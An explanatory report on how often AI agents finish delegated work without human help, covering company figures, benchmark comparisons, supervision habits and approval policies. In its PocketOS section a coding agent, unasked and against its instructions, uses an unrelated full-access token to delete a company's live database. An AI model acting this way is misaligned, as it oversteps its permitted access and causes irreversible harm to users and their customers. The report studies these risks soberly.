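OpenAI estimates that, without anyone stepping in, its agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October 2026. These were jobs the company's researchers wanted done, so they resemble the work a manager delegates more closely than benchmark problems do. Google and Anthropic have also published figures on how much of their own work AI does, but none of the three companies' figures shows agents finishing 80% of half-day jobs alone.

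### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) uses an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records into categories, to judge whether coding agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. The results cover only tasks for which OpenAI could find evidence of the true outcome. OpenAI groups the tasks into bands by the estimated time a person would need, and leaves out uncertain outcomes and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage projects.

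METR times people on most of its tasks, whereas OpenAI's hours are estimates. Leaving out the uncertain outcomes could also change the result considerably. Suppose staff delegate 100 tasks, and the classifier labels 30 of them uncertain and 46% of the other 70 successful. That makes 32 known successes, so the true rate for all 100 could be from 32% to 62%. It is probably in the lower part of that range, because agents tend to do best at tasks with a clear outcome.

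The classifier may also be too lenient. If it counted one in ten failures as a success, a measured 46% would mean a true rate of 40%. The AI judge in the Center for AI Safety's freelance test accepted two to three times as much work as people did. OpenAI's classifier may well be more accurate, because it has evidence of the real outcome.

An intervention is when a person corrects or redirects an agent while it works. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one intervention. The hours are OpenAI's estimate of how long a person would take, although Fortune (2026) described them as the time the agents took. If only tasks that agents finished alone had counted as successes, the success rate in that band would have fallen by more than half.

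OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), uses an updated method that counts tasks agents finished without any intervention, so the remaining tasks are not all failures. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but this figure includes any task an agent completed after a researcher stepped in.

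### What the figures show

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results of the November report.

| Tasks delegated by OpenAI's researchers | Finished without intervention |
|---|---|
| Two to four human hours, March | 23% |
| Two to four human hours, October | 46% |
| Four to eight human hours, March | 13% |
| Four to eight human hours, October | 35% |
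| Monitoring training runs for problems, August to October | 79% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users, August to October | 25% |

In seven months, agents' success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. The October figures suggest a rate of about 40% for a four-hour sales analysis, which is on the boundary between the two bands. At that rate, skipping a half-hour check that catches every error makes sense only if catching an error would save less than 50 minutes.

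The 79% success rate for monitoring is just below the informal 80% threshold, but monitoring is a poor candidate for unchecked work. An agent that misses a fault in a training run produces the same reassuring report as one watching a healthy run, and the fault may then waste days of expensive computing. The 25% success rate for inference code would look worse to most managers, although tests might expose many of those failures within minutes.

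OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't show how much the agents improved. For example, if staff had delegated only inference code in March, and monitoring had grown to 39% of their tasks by October, the average success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% even if the agents had not improved at either kind of work.

That example is extreme, but the September report has some evidence of a shift in this direction. Between January and August, monitoring runs and technical help were among the categories where agents' output grew most notably. OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level tasks and more long ones, which would lower the success rate. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this second effect, but three-hour tasks can still become harder.

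The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. This skill is useful to a company because a manager who learns to keep the forecasts and delegate the summaries gets more usable work from the same agent. But a newcomer who applies the 46% to all of a department's three-hour jobs would expect too much.

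### Why researchers delegate at these rates

OpenAI's staff don't wait for 80% reliability before using agents. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI, and more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. The median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from a little over $600 in mid-August.

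The delegation formula helps explain this. At a 46% success rate, delegating a three-hour task saves time if briefing the agent and checking the result take less than about 83 minutes, even if every unfinished attempt is useless. Most unfinished attempts are presumably of some use, since a researcher can often redirect the agent.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents were finishing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, so human direction is an important part of that definition. A system can still be useful if a person has to correct it several times a day.

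The formula leaves out the price of the agent, which is no longer trivial. At the $144 an hour that Kwa and colleagues assumed for a human expert, $2,400 would buy almost 17 hours of expert work. The agents may still be a bargain for OpenAI, which doesn't pay its own list prices and whose researchers presumably earn far more than $144 an hour. A manager who pays list price for a sales analysis would have to include the cost of failed attempts.

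Heavy use also does not show that the work is good. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, though the question was hypothetical.

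Checking all this output closely would be difficult. At ten minutes of reading per hour of agent time, a researcher would need 7.6 hours, nearly a full workday, to check 5.7 agent workdays. The actual time is probably lower, because agents spend some of their time waiting or on failed attempts that nobody needs to read.

One of OpenAI's own releases shows how an unnoticed error can spread. On 6 October, the company published mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Proofs are easier to check than most research, and outside mathematicians had a strong interest in checking these.

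### What Google and Anthropic report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released with a new model in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It concluded that people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

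The 12% figure can't be read as the success rate of Google's agents, because code changes range from a corrected typo to a month's work, and an engineer may contribute to a change that the agent could have finished alone. The figure also depends on habit and company rules, as well as the agents' ability. But it does show that writing most of the code is very different from doing most of the work without help.

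Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, which means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. It estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair.

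The 26% is a share of all the work, weighted by how long it would take people, whereas OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers delegated. Anthropic's figure doesn't give a success rate, because Claude would have led most of the work it was given if staff had tried it on 30% of the total, but only about a quarter if they had tried it on everything. Claude could also do "most of a task" while a person did the hard part. The ratings come partly from Claude itself, and other tests have found that AI models overrate their own work.

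METR saw more of Anthropic's data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't tell from the published report how often Claude's work needed correction.

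### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, compared these internal records with the horizons that benchmarks predict. Naam (2026) had already doubted, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that AI would soon improve itself at runaway speed. In November, after OpenAI published its new figures, he argued that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can score, and that real work is much messier.

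Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. The best model available on 1 September 2026 had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times as long as Naam's estimate for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times as long as the estimate for Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

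Naam made the same comparison for the models the two companies were using, and for the forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI reaches superhuman ability within a few years. The hours in the table follow from Naam's ratios if the internal horizons are 12 and 9 minutes throughout.

| Source of the predicted 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's work | Compared with Google's work |
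|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of the company's own models | 33 times as long (6.6 hours) | 41 times (6.2 hours) |
| *AI 2027* | 111 times (22 hours) | 114 times (17 hours) |
| Benchmark scores of the best model on 1 September | 133 times (26.7 hours) | 177 times (26.7 hours) |

The comparison with a company's own models is the fairest. The last row compares OpenAI's and Google's staff with the best model from any company, which they may not have been using, and this makes the gap about four times as large.

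OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of the 12 minutes. In METR's formula, the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time the task doubles in length. Take 2.8 hours as the typical length in the shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one, which is one doubling. The calculation for October then goes as follows:

1. A success rate of 46% means log-odds of ln(0.46/0.54), or −0.16. A rate of 35% means −0.62. Each doubling of task length therefore lowers the log-odds by 0.46.
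2. At 50% the log-odds are zero. Raising them from −0.16 to zero takes 0.16/0.46, or 0.35, halvings of the 2.8 hours. The 50% horizon is about 2 hours 13 minutes.
3. At 80% the log-odds are 1.39. Reaching that level takes 1.55/0.46, or 3.4, halvings, which gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

Sixteen minutes is close enough to Naam's 12 to make that estimate credible. Both horizons are close to METR's results for GPT-5, which is more than a year older than the models OpenAI's researchers were using in October.

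The estimate is fragile, though, because it extends a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. The 80% horizon would be 24 minutes if agents had finished 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, and between nine and ten minutes if they had finished 37%. A small error by the classifier could therefore change the estimate more than several months of progress would.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predict. The same calculation for March gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes, so it grew by only about a third in seven months. Over the same period, the 50% horizon grew from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling about every five months. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months. If the two bands are a reliable guide, OpenAI's agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable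 on short ones. The 80% trend is the relevant one for a manager hoping to stop checking.

### How much of the gap the replies explain

Naam's essay has an addendum on three objections from critics: that ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors, and that some of the tasks are impossible.

Researchers often attempt things that turn out not to work, and no agent can finish a task whose data don't exist. If a fifth of the tasks in each band were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, and OpenAI's agents would have succeeded at 57.5% of the possible tasks in the shorter band and about 44% in the longer one. With these rates, the same calculation gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16.

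That is a large correction, but impossible tasks can't account for the whole gap if they are equally common in both bands. Agents would have an 80% success rate on the possible tasks in the longer band only if more than 56% of that band's tasks were impossible. If the same share were impossible in the shorter band, fewer than 44% of its tasks could be finished, but agents finished 46%.

The benchmark figure is also an extrapolation. METR's November results suggest that the best models have a 50% horizon of about a working week. The 50% horizon is usually four to six times the 80% horizon, which would put their 80% horizon at roughly 7 to 10 hours. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would require a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours. The 6.2 and 6.6 hours that Naam calculates for the companies' own models fit METR's results much better, so a gap of 30 to 40 times is easier to defend than one of 133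 or 177.

Even METR's direct measurements are noisy at this length. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower bound is 2.3 times shorter than the estimate. ErnestScribbler separately found that a systematic error in the human timings could also shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. If both errors had made the benchmark horizons too long, OpenAI's gap would shrink from 33 times to about six. They could just as easily have made the horizons too short, in which case the true gap would be wider.

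A difference in how the two organisations measure human time could matter more than either. METR mostly times outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers in Kwa and colleagues' comparison. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, they are lower than METR's for the same job. At those ratios, a 12-minute job at OpenAI would count as 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold.

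The requirement that nobody intervene also widens the gap. METR's tasks come with full instructions, and nobody steps in during a run. A researcher may interrupt an agent to correct a mistake, add a forgotten detail or try a better idea. OpenAI's measure doesn't count an interrupted task as one the agent finished alone, even if the agent would have done the original job perfectly.

Together, these differences could explain most of the gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work. Even if they do, that doesn't necessarily make METR's longer horizons the right ones for a manager to use. A manager who calls the sales analysis a four-hour job is estimating the time for an analyst who knows the company. The manager will also probably give the agent brief instructions and need to add to them later. In both respects, the job is more like OpenAI's delegated tasks than METR's, although sales analysis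 and AI research require different skills.

The objection that staff delegate harder tasks as agents improve mainly concerns the trend in success rates. Suppose that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 60% on the kind of three-hour task that researchers delegated in March. If half of October's tasks were harder and agents succeeded at 32% of those, the average would be the reported 46%. Success rates at work may therefore rise slowly even if agents improve quickly, because people keep giving them jobs at the limit of their ability. A manager who gives an agent the same analysis every month would see the faster improvement.

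Forecasting records also make it hard to argue that AI progress in general has been disappointing. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, and found that the public, AI experts and especially professional-level forecasters had expected slower progress. Only AI company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low. Todd's findings and Cotra's revision are compatible with Naam's argument, which is about the most ambitious forecasts and the reliability of agents in everyday work.

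Anthropic may be far ahead, but this is harder to assess. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If so, OpenAI's and Google's records could understate what the best agents do for the companies that build them. But METR's assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and faster progress on benchmarks doesn't show how often an agent needs help.

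*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that OpenAI's latest model is not that far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, there should be a similar speedup at OpenAI. Agent use at OpenAI has grown enormously, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. That number also depends on available computing power, so it is weak evidence about the agents themselves.

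Naam wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. Success rates by estimated human time, with and without intervention, would show whether Anthropic's agents are closer to 80% on half-day tasks than OpenAI's were in October.

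## When people stop checking in practice

People who use AI agents tend to relax their supervision gradually as they gain experience, and companies tend to decide which actions a person must approve based on how much harm each could do. Neither group appears to wait for agents to reach a measured success rate, such as 80%. Some companies let agents' work through once it has passed automated tests, but most companies that run such tests have seen an AI system pass them and then fail a customer.

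### How supervision changes with experience

The most detailed usage records cover Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people used it in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they had switched on automatic approval. In these records, a turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

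| Form of supervision | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no approvals | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Automatic approval became more common gradually. As in the laboratory studies, a smooth average could hide individuals who each switched abruptly. But there is also no sign of a reliability threshold in the agent's longest turns. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, and the rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models. If many users had been waiting for the agent to become reliable enough, a better model should have produced a jump.

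The comparison by experience covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Experienced users approved more actions automatically, but they also interrupted the agent almost twice as often. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching for trouble. If the agent takes sixty steps to produce the sales analysis, a manager who approves every step can refuse a bad one, and so rarely needs to interrupt. A manager who uses automatic approval can look in from time to time and interrupt if the agent has left out the wrong returns. The second manager gives sixty fewer approvals but may understand the work just as well.

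The data are consistent with that interpretation but don't prove it. Both rates are averages over many users, so the people who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs, which need more correction. Interruptions don't always mean the user caught an error. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

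People who automatically approve an agent's steps may still check its results. A programmer can let the agent work alone for half an hour and then read all the code before adopting it. These figures don't measure how often people did that, so they don't show what share of the work nobody checked.

In software that other companies built on Anthropic's service, people supervised complex work less closely than simple work. A person had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One possible reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where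 there was none.

The agent does some of the supervision itself by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. These questions help a manager only if they come at the right moments, which Anthropic says it can't confirm.

Records from Anthropic's staff come closest to showing that people supervise agents less as the agents become more reliable. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This drop doesn't show that anyone decided to check less, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections even when it is watched just as closely.

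### Approving out of habit

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably for harmless routine commands, so even careful users would approve a large share of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This is a sensible way to divide attention, since a plan takes a few minutes to read and a bad one can waste hours, while a single command seldom needs close checking.

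It also means a dangerous command arrives after many harmless ones. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% did early in a session, but about 5% did after fifty or more requests. This decline resembles the complacency Parasuraman and colleagues found in simulated cockpits.

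At such a low detection rate, approving each command is hardly worth the time. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and refusing it saves 25 hours. A user who caught every dangerous command would save an average of nine seconds per command reviewed. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the saving falls to 1.2 seconds. At 5%, it is less than half a second, which is less time than it takes to read most commands.

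The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Anthropic was also using the result to promote a replacement for manual approval. Still, its customers had been abandoning manual approval without experimental evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests, and 62% of users had at some time used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about certain kinds of commands.

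In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on most of its plans to a mode in which an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Someone who started using Claude Code that autumn may therefore never have approved actions one at a time or chosen to stop doing so. Before the change, Anthropic tested how well the classifier blocks dangerous actions. Those tests don't show how often the agent's finished work is right, which is what the 80% rule is about.

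### What managers say they require

A survey of data executives comes closest to asking managers for a threshold. In August 2025, the Harris Poll interviewed 812 of them at large companies in eight countries for the software company Dataiku. Of these, 74% said they would return a process to people if the AI's error rate exceeded 6% (Dataiku, 2025). If an error means a failed result, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has an error rate of 20%, more than three times that limit, so these executives would refuse to use it.

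Dayanand reports in *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* that 38% of the executives in the same survey expect agents to be more than 80% accurate. If everyone answered both questions, at least 36% would withdraw AI at a 6% error rate but did not say they expected accuracy above 80%. Either these executives expect agents to fail their standard, or they took the two questions to be about different things. An executive might have had payroll in mind for one and first drafts for the other.

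The executives are less strict in practice than in what they say. Only 19% always require an agent to show its work before they approve it, and 59% said that AI inaccuracies had caused business problems in the past year. To hold an agent to a 6% limit, a manager would also need to measure its error rate, and it would take 49 checked results without a fault to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 6%.

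A fixed percentage may be the wrong standard for deciding when to stop checking. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026), an online survey of 300 people, defines accuracy as how well a result matches what the user wanted, within a tolerance that depends on the stakes and on how much it takes to correct an error. Similar factors set the no-check threshold, and they vary from task to task.

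In July 2025, Harvard Business Review's research service surveyed 603 business and technology leaders. Two companies that sell automation and cloud services sponsored the survey. Only 6% of the leaders fully trusted AI agents with core processes, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks and 39% kept them to supervised or less important work (Fortune, 2025).

A year later, the automation company Zapier surveyed 518 American directors and executives at companies with at least 100 employees and a written AI policy. In Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, their companies fall into four groups of broadly similar size:

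| How the company supervises AI | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| People approve every action that they can feasibly review | 26% |
| People approve most actions | 29% |
| People step in only for high-stakes actions | 30% |
| No human approval | 15% |

Companies with written policies agree so little that they probably aren't applying a common standard of reliability. Bad experiences haven't produced one either. Among executives whose companies had had AI-related problems, 49% thought their workplace supervised AI too much, compared with 9% of other executives. Gillespie suggests that reviewers may be approving work they have no time to read, or that companies that watch AI closely are the ones that notice its failures.

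### Passing a test instead of a person

Some software companies let certain changes made by an AI agent reach customers without human review, but only if the agent's work does well enough in automated evaluations. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys of this practice by the news site VentureBeat. In August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents either already allowed some such changes or were building systems to allow them within a year. In July, the share was 75%.

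The 56% combines 32% who already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, with 24% who were working towards allowing them. Of the 140 respondents in August, 16% deployed no autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on about 118 people. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could have been anywhere from 47% to 65%.

The July and August surveys had different respondents, and neither group was a random sample. Both were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. More of the August group had the final say on buying AI (53%, compared with 44% in July), but that doesn't explain the fall, because the share dropped even further among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. Other differences between the groups might explain it. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the surveys, which is very fast for one month and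 suggests that the August respondents worked at different kinds of organisation.

VentureBeat's earlier report, *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), is hard to fit into the trend. It found that two-thirds of 157 enterprises allowed or were building towards unreviewed changes. If that share included organisations without autonomous agents, the comparable figure for August is 47%, not 56%.

The surveys are more consistent on how far companies trust the tests. In the earlier survey, only one respondent in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. A company with hundreds of AI features would expect a few such failures even with good tests, so the 61% doesn't measure how often the tests catch faults.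 But such failures help explain why 42% of those deploying agents expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what it did:

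1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the software set aside for testing, and found that some login details didn't match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do so it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's account.
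4. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the live customer data. Railway's system carried out the command at once.

The deletion took nine seconds. The agent ran the command despite a rule in its instructions against destructive commands the user hadn't requested, and Railway's system didn't require confirmation. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent's reply was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. No one disputes the command itself, but a language model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

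The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

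In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab says that PocketOS eventually got its whole database back and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than it first appeared, though the incident had already disrupted the rental companies' Saturday. Abdelwahab also disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token had full powers. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway's process made it easy to create one with far more access than the job required.

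Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them. The route the agent used had no delay, because Railway built it for programs that people wrote in advance to do exactly what they wanted. Railway has since added the delay there.

A person could have stopped the deletion only if the agent had needed approval before carrying it out. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, reports that Crane was at his computer when it happened and learned of it from text messages about systems going down, so watching for trouble would not have prevented it. Reviewing the agent's finished work would not have helped either, because the data was gone before there was any work to review.

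A higher success rate doesn't protect against this either, unless it comes with fewer failures of this kind. Suppose two agents each do 1,000 tasks in a year. The first succeeds 80% of the time, and each of its 200 failures loses an hour. The second succeeds 99.9% of the time, but its only failure deletes a database and loses 2,000 hours. The second agent loses ten times as many hours, yet anyone comparing only success rates would choose it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case similar to PocketOS's, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season.

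### A court filing nobody had checked

An AI agent's written work can do harm even if the agent never runs a dangerous command. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawyers submitted a brief to a federal court in New York that relied on six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked the chatbot whether a case was real and got the reply that it was. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the citations after the court questioned them.

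The case involved a 2023 chatbot rather than a modern agent, and today's models invent sources less often. But it shows a gap in any policy based only on permissions. ChatGPT had no access to the court's systems and could delete nothing, so restricting its permissions would have changed nothing. Looking up each citation in a legal database would have exposed the problem within minutes.

The fault was also easy to find because the cited decisions didn't exist. If the brief had cited six real cases and misdescribed one, somebody would have had to read that case to find the error. An unread sales analysis is more likely to contain that kind of error, such as a real figure taken from the wrong column, and the client may be the first to notice.

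### Approval for actions that nobody can undo

Companies that require approval usually base the rule on the consequences of an action. In Gillespie's survey, 66% set approval rules by regulatory requirements, 52% by whether an action can be undone and 49% by the money or business impact involved. Most also vary the rules by department. Executives draw similar distinctions between tasks, with 79% willing to let AI update a customer record without telling them first but only 60% willing to let it approve a budget item of less than $1,000.

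Requiring approval only for irreversible actions is practical because it leaves people with few decisions. Of almost a million agent actions that Anthropic sampled, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). At that rate, an agent that took 250 actions in a day would ask for approval about twice. People are more likely to read a request if they get two a day than if they have already approved fifty that morning.

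It is hard to know which actions belong to the 0.8%. Claude classified the actions for Anthropic without seeing everything they affected. Deleting a volume at Railway was reversible through the website but not through the route the agent used, and PocketOS didn't know that its token allowed deletion. Crane concludes that instructions to the agent are only advice, and that the systems it connects to must enforce the limits, with tokens that work for only one job, backups stored elsewhere, and a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself.

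Many companies also limit how many steps an agent can take before it stops. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) summarises research led by Melissa Pan, which surveyed more than 300 teams with agents in real use. Reliability was their biggest difficulty, and most responded by making the agents simpler. In 68% of cases, the agent ran for fewer than ten steps at a time. These teams put agents to work without waiting for them to become reliable, by giving them jobs in which a failure would do little harm.

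Limits of this kind lower the success rate at which checking stops being worthwhile. In the earlier example, each of the agent's errors loses an hour, except for one in twenty that loses 200 hours, so the no-check threshold for a half-hour check is above 95%. If the 200-hour error is a deleted database, the manager can give the agent a copy of the sales data that it can read but not change. The worst error then also loses about an hour, and the threshold falls to 50%. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time therefore needs checking if it can change the data, but not if it can only read a copy. But if the 200-hour error is a wrong total that leads someone to order the wrong stock, read-only access won't prevent it, and someone still has to read the analysis.
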